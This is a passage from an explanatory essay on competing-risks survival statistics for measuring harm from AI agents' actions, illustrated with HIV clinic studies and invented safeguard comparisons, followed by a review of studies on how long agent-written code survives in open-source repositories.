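The choice of predictors determines whether the weights help. *Informative Censoring* gives the example of 100 patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19, of whom 80 go home before day 30. Each of the 20 still in hospital then counts as five. But giving every patient the same weight means assuming that the 80 would have died at the same rate as the 20 who were too ill to leave. For deaths within 28 days, Piovani and colleagues instead keep discharged patients in the calculation as survivors until day 28, because patients who have recovered from an acute infection are very unlikely to relapse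 in that time.

The invented company would have a similar problem if it had recorded only each customer's subscription plan and closures were equally common on every plan. Each of the 900 remaining customers would get a weight of 1.11, and the estimate would still be 5.6 per cent.

Even with good predictors, the method assumes that leaving is unrelated to harm among customers with similar records. In the example, harmed and unharmed customers with a failed payment were equally likely to leave. If the harmed customers had been more likely to leave, for an unrecorded reason, the estimate would have been too low. Tsiatis's result applies within each group as well as to all customers together, so nobody can tell from the log whether this happened.

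The method also requires some similar customers to keep their accounts open. If all 160 customers with a failed payment had closed their accounts, no remaining customers could have represented them. If only two had stayed, each would have counted as 80, and the estimate would have depended almost entirely on what happened to those two. *Impact of the DREAMS interventions on Common mental disorders among adolescent girls*, a study of young women in Kenya, checks for this problem by plotting the weights and looking for extreme values.

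### Contacting people who left

A company can also ask a random sample of former customers what happened to them. Suppose it contacts 20 of the 100 who closed their accounts and finds that the agent harmed 10. Each person in the sample represents five, so the agent harmed an estimated 50 of those who left. Adding the 50 harmed customers the company had already discovered gives 100, or 10 per cent of all customers. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, which is small compared with the 5 points the company would otherwise have missed.

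HIV clinics in sub-Saharan Africa have used this method because many patients stop attending and the clinics do not learn whether they have died. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients and patients lost to follow-up* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 had been lost to follow-up. Health workers tried to trace 2,892 of the lost patients and found out whether 2,163 were alive; 17 per cent of those 2,163 had died. Including these results raised the estimated two-year mortality of all patients from 1.9 to 7.0 per cent.

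*Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* (Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues, 2013) checked the method at a clinic in Uganda against a research cohort in which almost nobody was lost to follow-up.

| Time since starting treatment | Clinic, before correction | Clinic, after tracing | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| 2 years | 6.6% | 15.8% | 17.5% |
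| 3 years | 7.4% | 18.5% | 19.0% |

The corrected figures are much closer to the research group's than the uncorrected ones are, especially by the third year. The match may be partly luck, because the three-year estimate has a confidence interval of 12.3 to 27.2 per cent and more of the research group had advanced disease at the start (89 per cent, compared with 71). The clinic had lost 806 patients, had contact details for only 406 and found 176 of those, so each patient found had to represent about 4.6 lost patients.

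A company that surveys its former customers would face the same difficulty. Suppose that only 12 of the 20 former customers reply, and 8 of them report harm. Treating the 12 as typical gives an estimate of 11.7 per cent for all customers, which is too high because harmed customers were more likely to reply. If we assume nothing about the 8 who did not reply, the figure could be anywhere from 9 to 13 per cent (ignoring sampling error), which is still a much narrower range than the original 5 to 15. A survey also misses harm that customers have not noticed, so the company should examine their old records if it still has them.

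Tracing works for closed accounts because someone can still find out what happened to the customers. It cannot recover the net risk after a complete rollback, because the harm that would have followed never happened. The nearest substitute is to take a random sample of the reversed changes and judge what they would have done, either by asking reviewers or by testing the changes in a copy of the system. Such a test could show that a wrong bank account number would have misdirected a payment, but it could hardly show whether anyone would have discovered the mistake within 90 days.

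### Varying the assumption about leavers

If nobody can trace the customers who left, the analyst can still report how much the answer depends on them. In the closed-accounts example, let κ be the ratio of the proportion harmed among leavers to the proportion harmed among stayers. The 900 stayers included 50 harmed customers, so:

Share harmed = [50 + 100 × κ × (50/900)] / 1,000

| κ | Harmed customers among the 100 who left | Share harmed overall |
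|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 27.8 | 7.8% |
| 9 | 50 | 10.0% |
| 18 | 100 | 15.0% |

Censoring is equivalent to setting κ = 1, but the true value is 9, so censoring understates harm. The cumulative incidence equals the share harmed only if no leaver was harmed (κ = 0). The maximum is κ = 18, at which every leaver was harmed.

Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, developed a version of this analysis for event times. Their ratio, ρ, is the hazard of the event among subjects after they leave observation, divided by the hazard among those still under observation. A value of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and 0 and infinity give Peterson's bounds. If actions in the rollback cohort would have had ρ times the usual 2 per cent chance of discovery at each check after their rollback, the net risk by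 day 90 would be 6.9 per cent for ρ = 2, 9.7 per cent for ρ = 5 and 14.2 per cent for ρ = 10.

Restricting ρ to a plausible range can narrow the bounds considerably. Slud and Rubinstein analysed 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating deaths from heart attacks as the event and deaths from strokes or blood clots in the lung as censored. At 51 months, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of death from a heart attack was 69 per cent. Peterson's bounds were 57 and 83 per cent, but restricting ρ to values between 0.5 and 2 narrowed them to 64 and 74 per cent.

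They also found that the Kaplan–Meier estimate was badly wrong only when many subjects left early and the tendency to leave was strongly related to the risk of death. In one calculation, they divided a population into five equal groups with different death rates, and about two thirds of the subjects left early. When the true probability of death was 80 per cent, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 69 per cent if the high-risk groups left fastest and 91 per cent if they left slowest.

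A range of 0.5 to 2 may be much too narrow for agents. In the targeted-rollback example, all 80 of the reversed actions would have led to a discovery, compared with 20 of the other 920, so the ratio of the two proportions is 46. Engineers who look for mistakes try to make this ratio as high as possible.

Data from HIV clinics also suggest that the ratio can be large. In *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, Brinkhof, Spycher and colleagues (2010) used earlier tracing studies to predict how much faster lost patients died in five African treatment programmes. They then simulated death times for those patients and recalculated one-year mortality. The predicted ratio of death rates ranged from 6 to 23, and the adjustment raised estimated mortality by 27 to 73 per cent. The size of the correction also depended on the share of patients lost. In Gugulethu, South Africa, where the ratio was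 23 but only 8 per cent of patients were lost, the estimate rose by 34 per cent. At the Lighthouse clinic in Malawi, where the ratio was 6 but 29 per cent were lost, it rose by 56 per cent.

Ratios from one place may not apply elsewhere. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* found that in five southern African countries, mortality among young patients whom researchers traced after they stopped attending was only slightly higher than among those still in care (13.4 compared with 12.6 per cent). In South Africa's Western Cape, where researchers found lost patients through linked health records, it was lower than among those in care. Some patients stop attending because they have died, and others because they have moved to another clinic. Similarly, some customers close accounts for reasons unrelated to an agent's mistakes.

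A company may not need to know κ exactly. Suppose it would withdraw the billing agent if the agent had harmed more than 8 per cent of customers. The formula gives 8 per cent at κ = 5.4, when 30 of the 100 leavers were harmed. The company then only has to decide whether more than 30 were harmed. If it sampled 20 leavers and found that 10 had been harmed, that would suggest the total is above 30.

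## How can two safeguards be compared?

An analyst can compare two safeguards by how fast people discover harm from the actions still in place, or by the share of all actions found to have caused harm by a set date. The two comparisons can give different results if engineers roll back more actions under one safeguard than under the other.

In an invented example, an agent executes 10,000 actions under each of two safeguards, A and B. Safeguard B includes a tool that makes changes easier to reverse. Under both safeguards, a clerk discovers harm at each monthly check from 2 per cent of the actions that have had no event. Engineers completely roll back another 18 per cent of those actions each month under A and 38 per cent under B. All actions have 90 days of follow-up.

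| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly hazard of discovery | 2% | 2% | 1.00 |
| Monthly hazard of rollback | 18% | 38% | 2.11 |
| Discovery by day 90 | 4.88% | 3.92% | 0.80 |
| Rollback by day 90 | 43.92% | 74.48% | 1.70 |

The last two rows are cumulative incidences from the Aalen–Johansen calculation. The hazard of discovery is the same under A and B, but the clerk discovers 488 harms under A and 392 under B because fewer of B's actions are still in place at the second and third checks.

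### Cox and Fine–Gray regression

Statisticians usually compare groups with a regression model, which can also adjust for differences such as the type of action. The most common choice is the Cox model, applied here to the cause-specific hazard of discovery:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The variable x is 0 for actions under safeguard A and 1 for actions under safeguard B. The hazard under A, h₀(t), can have any shape. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the hazard under B divided by the hazard under A, and the model assumes that it stays the same over time.

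To estimate β, the analyst compares the actions that led to a discovery with all the actions at risk on the same day. On day 60, 8,000 actions under A and 6,000 under B have had no event, so B has 43 per cent of the actions at risk. B also has 120 of the 280 discoveries, again 43 per cent, so the hazard ratio is 1.

Fine and Gray's 1999 model has the same form but uses the *subdistribution hazard*, which keeps rolled-back actions in the risk set. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* explains that a subject with a competing event stays at risk forever and has an infinite time to the main event. With monthly checks, the subdistribution hazard is the number of discoveries that month divided by the number of actions with no earlier discovery, including those engineers have rolled back.

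| Day | Safeguard | No event so far | Rolled back earlier | Discoveries | Cause-specific hazard | Subdistribution hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 2% | 2.00% |
| 30 | B | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 2% | 2.00% |
| 60 | A | 8,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 2% | 1.63% |
| 60 | B | 6,000 | 3,800 | 120 | 2% | 1.22% |
| 90 | A | 6,400 | 3,240 | 128 | 2% | 1.33% |
| 90 | B | 3,600 | 6,080 | 72 | 2% | 0.74% |

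The cause-specific hazard ratio is 1 throughout, but the subdistribution hazard ratio falls from 1 on day 30 to 0.75 on day 60 and 0.56 on day 90.

Including actions that can no longer lead to a discovery seems strange, and Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, try to remove the puzzle with a simple identity:

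Subdistribution hazard = reduction factor × cause-specific hazard

The reduction factor is the share of the Fine–Gray risk set that has had no competing event. On day 90 it is 66 per cent for A (6,400 of 9,640) and 37 per cent for B (3,600 of 9,680). Since the cause-specific hazards are equal, the ratio of 0.56 comes entirely from the reduction factors, which differ because of the rollbacks.

The subdistribution hazard has the advantage of determining the cumulative incidence by itself. With cause-specific hazards, an analyst needs both the hazard of discovery and the hazard of rollback to calculate the cumulative incidence.

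Each model assumes that its own hazard ratio is constant, and Putter and colleagues show that the two assumptions can rarely both hold. Fitting the Fine–Gray model to the example anyway averages the three ratios and gives about 0.80, close to the ratio of the two cumulative incidences. If the same monthly hazards continued for a year, the model would give about 0.53. A Fine–Gray ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also states the length of follow-up.

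The calculation needs an extra step when some actions have shorter follow-up than others, because nobody knows how long a rolled-back action would otherwise have been followed. The Fine–Gray method gives each rolled-back action a weight that shrinks over time. For example, if a quarter of the actions followed to day 30 reach the analysis date before day 60, an action rolled back on day 30 counts as 0.75 of an action on day 60. If the company introduced B later than A, B's actions have had less follow-up, so the analyst should estimate the weights separately for each safeguard.

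*Gray's test* checks whether two cumulative incidence curves differ by more than chance would explain. The log-rank test, applied to discoveries with rollbacks coded as censoring, checks whether the cause-specific hazards differ. In the example, the log-rank test finds no difference at all, while Gray's test finds a difference so large that chance alone would produce one like it in only about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. With 1,000 actions under each safeguard instead of 10,000, chance would produce a difference that large in about 30 per cent of comparisons. Both tests treat the actions as independent, so they overstate the evidence for a difference if one investigation or one restored database accounts for many of the events.

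### Fewer discoveries without less harm

If B's rollbacks are complete, its lower cumulative incidence is a real benefit. The clerk discovers 96 fewer harms because engineers reversed the actions before they did any damage. But engineers reverse 3,056 more actions under B, or about 32 for each discovery avoided, and most of those actions may have been useful.

Now suppose the numbers are the same but the competing event is account closure. Safeguard B asks customers to approve every change, which annoys them, and 38 per cent of the remaining customers close their accounts each month instead of 18 per cent. The company counts only harm that customers report through their accounts, so nobody can report harm after closure. The cumulative incidences are still 4.88 and 3.92 per cent, and the regression models and Gray's test give the same results as before. But closing an account does not undo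 a wrong charge, so if customers leave for reasons unrelated to harm, the agent has harmed the same share of them under both safeguards.

For this question, the analyst should treat closure as censoring. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is then 5.88 per cent for both safeguards, which correctly shows no benefit. This estimate would be wrong if harmed customers were more likely to leave, as in the closed-accounts example in the previous section.

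Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) give an extreme medical example in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*. A drug that immediately killed every patient through heart disease would prevent all deaths from prostate cancer. Similarly, if a safeguard irritated customers so much that they all left on the first day, reported harm would fall to zero.

### When better detection looks like more harm

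A safeguard can also change how easily people notice harm. In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of an agent's actions are harmful under either of two safeguards, and nobody rolls anything back. Under the first safeguard, people discover 10 per cent of the undiscovered harms each month. Under the second, which adds better monitoring, they discover 30 per cent.

After three months, people have discovered harm from 2.7 per cent of actions under the first safeguard (0.10 × [1 − 0.9³]) and 6.6 per cent under the second (0.10 × [1 − 0.7³]). A Cox model would give a hazard ratio of about 2.5, which a reader might misread as meaning that better monitoring makes the agent more than twice as dangerous. The Fine–Gray model gives the same ratio because there are no competing events.

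The ratio also changes with time:

| Month | Hazard with 10% detection | Hazard with 30% detection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 3.00% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.91% | 2.16% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.83% | 1.55% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.62% | 0.55% | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.34% | 0.07% | 0.2 |

From the sixth month, the better-monitored actions have the lower hazard, because people have already found most of the harmful ones. The agent and the quality of monitoring have not changed. Young and colleagues use this kind of selection to explain why a hazard ratio does not generally measure a causal effect, even in a randomised trial. Each hazard describes only the subjects that have not yet had an event, and the treatment affects which subjects those are.

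For the same reason, a safeguard that reduces harm can appear to increase it. If the second safeguard also halved the share of harmful actions to 5 per cent, people would still discover harm from 3.3 per cent of actions under it within three months, compared with 2.7 per cent under the first. The company might then abandon the second safeguard even though it had prevented half of the harm.

To separate the two effects, the company needs to look equally hard for harm under both safeguards. Auditors could examine 500 randomly chosen actions under each, without knowing which safeguard applied. If they recognised every harmful action, they would expect to find about 50 under the first safeguard and 25 under the second.

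### Three causal questions

A company choosing a safeguard wants to know what effect it would have. Young and colleagues distinguish two effects, each a difference in risk by a set date.

The *total effect* is the difference in the cumulative incidence of discovery between two safeguards when competing events happen as usual. In the first example, switching from A to B lowers the incidence by 0.96 percentage points. This includes any effect that works through rollbacks.

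The *direct effect* is the difference between the two safeguards' net risks. A net risk is the risk of discovery if competing events could not happen. If rollbacks are independent of harm, both safeguards in the example have a net risk of 5.88 per cent, so the direct effect is zero.

Estimating the total effect requires the weaker assumptions. If the company assigns safeguards at random and follows every action for 90 days, the difference between the two safeguards in the raw proportion of actions with a discovery is an unbiased estimate. If some follow-up ends early, the analyst must also assume independent censoring. A company can defend these assumptions because it controls the assignment and the length of follow-up. Randomising whole accounts would usually be better than randomising single actions, because restoring one account's database could reverse actions under both safeguards.

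Even with randomisation, a comparison can mislead if the analyst counts only executed actions and a safeguard blocks some actions before execution. Suppose customers make 1,000 requests under each safeguard, and 60 of each 1,000 would lead to harm if nothing were blocked. The first safeguard blocks nothing, and the second blocks 20 harmful and 480 harmless actions. The rate of harm per executed action is then 6 per cent under the first safeguard and 8 per cent under the second, although the second reduces the number of harmful actions from 60 to 40. The analyst should therefore also report harm per request, because a safeguard cannot change how many requests the company assigned to it.

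An estimate of the direct effect is much harder to defend, even with random assignment. It needs the same two assumptions as the weighting method in the previous section: the log must record everything that affects both rollback and harm, and some actions of every recorded type must stay in place. The second assumption fails if engineers roll back every payment with an obviously wrong account number.

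The intervention must also make sense. Nobody can prevent all deaths from other causes, but a company could switch off rollbacks in a copy of its system, subject to the limits of such tests described earlier.

### Separating a safeguard into parts

*Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) proposes a third approach for treatments with two components, one acting on the event of interest and the other on the competing event. The *separable direct effect* is the effect of changing only the first component, and the *separable indirect effect* is the effect of changing only the second.

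One example is a trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer. The drug suppresses testosterone, which may slow the cancer, but it also seems to increase deaths from heart disease. The analysis compares it with a placebo and with an imagined drug that suppresses testosterone equally well but doesn't affect other causes of death. The estimated risk of dying of prostate cancer within three years was 21 per cent with the placebo, 14 per cent with the real drug and 15 per cent with the imagined one. About 6 of the 7 percentage points of benefit therefore seem to come from suppressing testosterone, and about 1 from patients dying of something else first.

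Young and colleagues reached a less favourable result from the same trial when they estimated the direct effect at five years. The total effect was a 7-percentage-point reduction in prostate cancer deaths, but the estimated reduction was only 3 points if nobody could die of other causes. The two analyses were for different questions and periods. With only 252 patients in the comparison, the confidence intervals at five years were also wide enough to include no effect.

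Software is easier to divide into components than a drug. Suppose that a new safeguard combines an approval step, which halves the monthly hazard of discovery from 2 to 1 per cent by catching harmful actions before execution, with an undo tool, which raises the monthly hazard of rollback from 18 to 38 per cent. The company can switch each component on or off at random. With invented hazards that stay constant, the cumulative incidence of discovery after three months is:

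| | No undo tool | Undo tool |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 4.88% | 3.92% |
| Approval step | 2.47% | 1.98% |

The full safeguard reduces the cumulative incidence by 2.90 points. Adding the undo tool first lowers it by 0.96 points, and then adding the approval step lowers it by another 1.94. In the opposite order, the approval step lowers it by 2.41 points and the undo tool by 0.48. Both orders give the same total, apart from rounding, but the undo tool prevents fewer discoveries when the approval step has already removed some of the harm.

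If the company tested only the complete safeguard against no safeguard, it would observe only the 1.98 and 4.88 per cent figures. Estimating the other two requires what Stensrud and colleagues call *dismissible component conditions*. Under these conditions, among similar actions that have had no event yet, the undo tool does not change the hazard of discovery, and the approval step does not change the hazard of rollback.

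The first condition would fail if the undo tool helped engineers find and reverse harmful actions in particular, because fewer of the remaining actions would be harmful and the hazard of discovery would fall. The analyst could adjust for this if the log recorded why engineers had suspected those actions. With all four combinations in the experiment, the company could check the condition by comparing the hazard of discovery with and without the undo tool.

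Even a four-way experiment may not separate direct from indirect effects. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) notes that the original definition of separable effects assumes neither component affects a common cause of the two events. An approval step might lead an agent to make smaller changes, which are less harmful and easier to reverse. The experiment would still measure the approval step's effect on discovered harm, but part of that effect would come through rollback.

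This breakdown is useful when a company could keep one component of the safeguard and drop the other, for example because customers dislike approving changes. A company that can only accept or reject the whole safeguard does not need it.

### The debate over Fine–Gray models

Medical statisticians disagree about when the Fine–Gray model is useful. Kim points out that the model is built on the cumulative incidence, so its results agree with the difference between the curves even when the ratio is not constant. In *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses*, Jay, Eskander and colleagues (2026) recommend the Fine–Gray model for predicting how many people in a population will have an event, and the cause-specific model for studying what causes the event. They advise reading the subdistribution hazard ratio mainly for its direction, because its size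 does not give the absolute risk.

For agents, the size of the ratio is more informative than this advice suggests. When discoveries are rare and the ratio is constant, it nearly equals the ratio of the cumulative incidences. But a company still cannot work out from it how many cases to expect, because a ratio of 0.80 could describe a fall from 5 to 4 per cent or from 0.05 to 0.04 per cent.

*Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (Wang and Du, 2026) defends the Cox model as the main analysis for heart trials. In its simulations, the Cox and Fine–Gray models gave almost the same ratio when about 1 per cent of patients a year died of causes unrelated to the heart. The results differed substantially only when competing events were common and the treatment affected them differently from the main event. Wang and Du also object to using a Fine–Gray model to check a Cox model,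 because the two estimate different quantities. Agreement between them does not show that rollback is independent of harm.

Rollbacks of agent actions could be far more common than those deaths, so companies cannot rely on the two models agreeing. The Cox ratio can also mislead. Suppose that a treatment's underlying effect is a hazard ratio of 0.80, competing events occur at 5 per cent a year without treatment, the treatment raises that rate by half, and the two kinds of event are strongly correlated. According to one of Wang and Du's formulas, a Cox model would then give a ratio of 0.49. The treatment looks much better than it is because competing events remove more of the high-risk patients from the treated group. A safeguard that sped up the rollback of risky actions could lower the Cox ratio in the same way, without making the agent's own actions any safer.

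Young and colleagues advise against routinely using any hazard ratio as a measure of causal effect when there are competing events, but they do not object to estimating hazards as a step towards the cumulative incidence. With random assignment and complete follow-up, a company can estimate the total effect without a model by comparing the proportions under the two safeguards. Regression is more useful when the safeguards were applied to different kinds of actions or when the company wants predictions for particular accounts.

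If analysts fit separate Fine–Gray models to discovery and rollback, the predicted probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent. Austin, Steyerberg and Putter prove that this can happen in *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk* (2021). For example, the models might give one kind of change a 97 per cent chance of rollback and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, although only one of the two can come first. Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter advise against this approach in *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine-Gray models* (2024). Calculating both probabilities from the cause-specific hazards avoids the problem.

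There is more agreement about what to report. Latouche and colleagues recommended in 2013 that every competing-risks analysis give the cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidences for all event types. Jay and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of model where possible, with absolute risks at fixed times. For the first pair of safeguards, that would mean reporting all four rows of the opening table, so readers could see that the hazard of discovery had not changed and the hazard of rollback had roughly doubled.

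Combining the events into one outcome would hide this. By day 90, 48.8 per cent of actions under A and 78.4 per cent under B have had either a discovery or a rollback, so B would look worse to a reader who took both events to be bad. Kim gives a medical example in which the effects cancel out instead. Among older transplant patients, less intense preparatory treatment was associated with fewer deaths from the treatment (a subdistribution hazard ratio of 0.57) but more relapses (1.71). The hazard ratio for the combined outcome was 1.16, which was not statistically significant, so an analyst who looked only at that figure could have missed both differences.

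## What have survival studies of AI agents found?

Researchers have used survival analysis to study how soon people change the code that agents write, and how many steps an agent takes before it ends a task in a particular way. None of these studies follows executed actions until someone discovers harm, while treating rollback or account closure as a competing event. The studies of code come closest, because they count every line an agent contributed and can date each later change. In the code studies, agents' code has appeared to last longer than human code, about as long, or not as long, depending partly on how the researchers measured it.

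### Code merged into real projects

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a *pull request* is a proposal to change a project. If the maintainers accept it, they merge the new lines into the project. The project's history records each later change as a dated *commit*, so a merged line resembles an executed action with an unusually complete log. Researchers can measure time from the merge and include all the lines that never cause trouble.

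Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' commits from author names, email addresses and signatures, and treated the rest as human, although AI may have helped with some of them. A line survived until a later commit changed or deleted it. They censored lines that were still unchanged when the study ended.

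By then, 75.8 per cent of agents' lines and 65.6 per cent of human lines were still unchanged. This raw comparison favours the agents because their lines were newer on average, which left less time for anyone to change them. The study's Cox model accounts for this, compares lines only within the same repository and adjusts for file type. It found that later commits changed agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate for human lines, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.85 to 1.45, so the true rate for agents' lines could have been anywhere from 15 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher.

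The result was different for corrective changes, which Xia and Miller defined as bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (commits that undo an earlier commit). Agents' lines received these changes at 1.49 times the rate for human lines, with an interval of 1.05 to 2.12. The absolute difference was small. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of human lines.

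The analysis of corrective changes treated changes for any other purpose, such as adding a feature or reorganising the code, as competing events, because nobody can fix a bug in a line that has already been replaced. A Fine–Gray model, which keeps the replaced lines in the risk set, gave a ratio of 1.46, almost the same as the Cox model's 1.49. The two ratios would have differed more if other changes had removed many more lines from one group than from the other, but the overall rates of change were similar.

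These definitions suit a study of maintenance, but two of them would cause errors in a study of harm. A revert counts as the event of interest, but in a study of harm, a complete revert before any damage is a competing event. And replacing a line counts as a competing event even if the line has already done damage. Suppose a faulty line rounds invoices up for two months, until a programmer replaces it while adding a new currency. Nobody will fix that line, but customers can still discover that they overpaid.

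Xia and Miller do not give a separate rule for deleted files. Since deleting a line ends its survival, deleting a file would end the survival of every line in it, and each of those events would have the same purpose as the commit that deleted the file. A single decision to remove an old component could produce thousands of events.

The study excluded inactive projects. Each project needed at least 10 commits a month over the past six months, at least 10 pull requests each from agents and humans, and agents' pull requests in at least three months. These conditions excluded 2,631 of 2,860 candidate projects. Requiring activity is reasonable because even faulty lines stay unchanged in an abandoned project when nobody is reading them. But the filter also removes projects that people abandoned because the code had become too hard to maintain, and projects where people tried an agent briefly and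 gave up.

In some of the remaining projects, agents' lines changed much sooner than human lines, and in others much later. Xia and Miller tested six project characteristics that might explain this variation. The share of pull requests merged without review had the clearest association with it. For each additional 10 percentage points, the ratio of the agents' rate of change to the human rate was about 6 per cent higher. Together, the six characteristics explained only 6 per cent of the variation.

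### How measurement choices change the answer

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to agents. *Will It Survive?* tested the idea that agents' code is "disposable", meaning that maintainers merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. The researchers followed the lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until 31 December 2025, so every line had at least five months of follow-up. They also separated Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer, from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise more closely.

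In the main analysis, agents' lines changed at 0.83 times the rate of human lines in the same repositories. The ratio was 0.76 for the supervised assistants, which differed significantly from 1, and 0.95 for Devin, which did not. This analysis gave every pull request the same total weight, however many lines it added. When every line had the same weight instead, neither ratio differed significantly from 1.

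Weighting matters because a few pull requests contain a large share of the lines. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical repository in which one human pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody changes. The reformatting affects 91 per cent of the human lines but 1 per cent of the human pull requests. Researchers studying harm would similarly have to choose between counting instructions and counting records if one instruction led an agent to update 10,000 customer records.

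Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then reanalyzed the same 854,139 lines to test how much the answer depended on choices like this. They ran 88 analyses, each with a different combination of choices about how to track a line, which files to include, what counts as a change, whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests, and whether to compare code across all repositories or only within each one. For each group of agents, 22 analyses compared code across all repositories and 22 compared it only within each one. The table shows how many of each 22 found that agents' code changed significantly later or sooner than human code.

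| Agents | Comparison | Standard errors | Later | No clear difference | Sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Across repositories | Lines treated as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Devin | Across repositories | Clustered by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Devin | Across repositories | Clustered by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin | Within repositories | Clustered by repository | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Supervised assistants | Across repositories | Clustered by repository | 13 | 9 | 0 |
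| Supervised assistants | Within repositories | Clustered by repository | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The first three rows contain the same 22 estimates for Devin and differ only in how the standard errors were calculated, yet the number of analyses in which Devin's code changed sooner falls from 15 to 3. A single commit often changes hundreds of lines, so those lines are not independent observations, just as many harms revealed by one investigation are not. In the main comparison of Devin's lines with human lines, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio was 0.008 when the researchers treated lines as independent and 0.38 when they clustered by repository. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.90 in both cases, but the confidence interval was 0.88 to 0.91 with the first method and 0.43 to 1.89 with the second.

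Rahman and colleagues also checked how often chance alone would produce such results, by shuffling the authorship labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeating the analyses each time. With errors clustered by repository, about 35 per cent of the shuffles gave at least three results in which code labelled as Devin's changed sooner. When the analysis treated lines as independent, about 9 per cent gave at least 15 such results, so even that many was not especially surprising.

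The lack of a clear difference within repositories is weak evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 repositories contained both. The researchers calculate that, with so few repositories, they could reliably have detected a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

Code from the supervised assistants had a lower estimated rate of change than human code in 42 of the 44 analyses, and more results were significant than shuffling would usually produce. Much of this pattern comes from Copilot, whose lines changed at 0.65 times the human rate within the same repositories (interval 0.46 to 0.95). The intervals for the other three assistants all included 1.

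The estimates for Devin depended heavily on the unit of analysis. Its code changed at 0.90 times the human rate when each line counted once, 1.19 times when each pull request counted once, and 1.56 times when each block of consecutive new lines counted once. Most of the difference comes from one pull request that added 36,537 lines, about 42 per cent of all Devin's code in the study. Fewer than 5 per cent of those lines changed. Without that pull request, the ratio per line would have been 1.42.

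Other choices added events to the data that had never happened. A simple way to track a line of code is to check whether the text at its original line number is still the same, but the line then seems to have changed if someone inserts a new line above it or renames the file. On one sample, this method recorded changes to 64.5 per cent of the human-written lines, compared with 29.0 per cent when Rahman and colleagues followed each line through moves and renames. When they checked 299 lines by hand, 36 per cent of the changes reported by the simple method were real, compared with 99 per cent for the method that followed lines. An automated search of an agent's log for reversed or altered records could make similar mistakes, for example if a company moved its records to a new database.

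Including code that nobody writes by hand also distorted the comparison. Projects often store copies of other people's software, or files that a program generates, and replace them in bulk. Of the 205,180 such lines the researchers identified, 96 per cent were in human pull requests, most of them in a single file. When they included these lines in a comparison across repositories, agents' code seemed to change at less than 0.4 times the rate of human code. Without them, the ratio was about 0.9.

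Even after this cleaning, deletions of whole files made up 28 per cent of the changes to lines written by humans, 29 per cent of the changes to Devin's lines and 16 per cent of the changes to the supervised assistants' lines. A team may delete a file because it was faulty or because the project no longer needs it, and both kinds of deletion count equally as changed lines.

Two other studies of merged code also disagree. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) associates agents' contributions with more rewriting over time than human code, but *To What Extent Does Agent generated Code Require Maintenance* (2026) reports that people maintain AI-generated files less often. The second study counted changes to files, which usually contain many lines, so their results could differ even if agents' code behaved identically in both studies.

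### Are agents' lines really more likely to need fixing?

The higher rate of corrective changes is the finding most closely related to harm. Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data and got a ratio of 0.68 when they classified commits mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used large language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

I don't think this refutes the original 1.49. The language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The keyword rules reached only 0.38, so the more reliable method gave the result closer to the original. The repeat also used different projects and dates. Xia and Miller, who combined rules with a language model, reported a kappa of 0.94 between their classifier and one researcher's labels,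 but on only 100 commits. Together, the two studies suggest that agents' lines may receive more corrective changes, but how many more is quite uncertain.

Xia and Miller also compared agents and humans using a measure that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to make a fix. They ran the same scanning program over the code before and after each commit and counted new security warnings. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as humans, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Using the same scan for all code keeps better detection from being mistaken for more harm. But some of the warnings may be false, and a real weakness does no harm unless someone exploits it.

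### Why a fix is only a proxy for discovered harm

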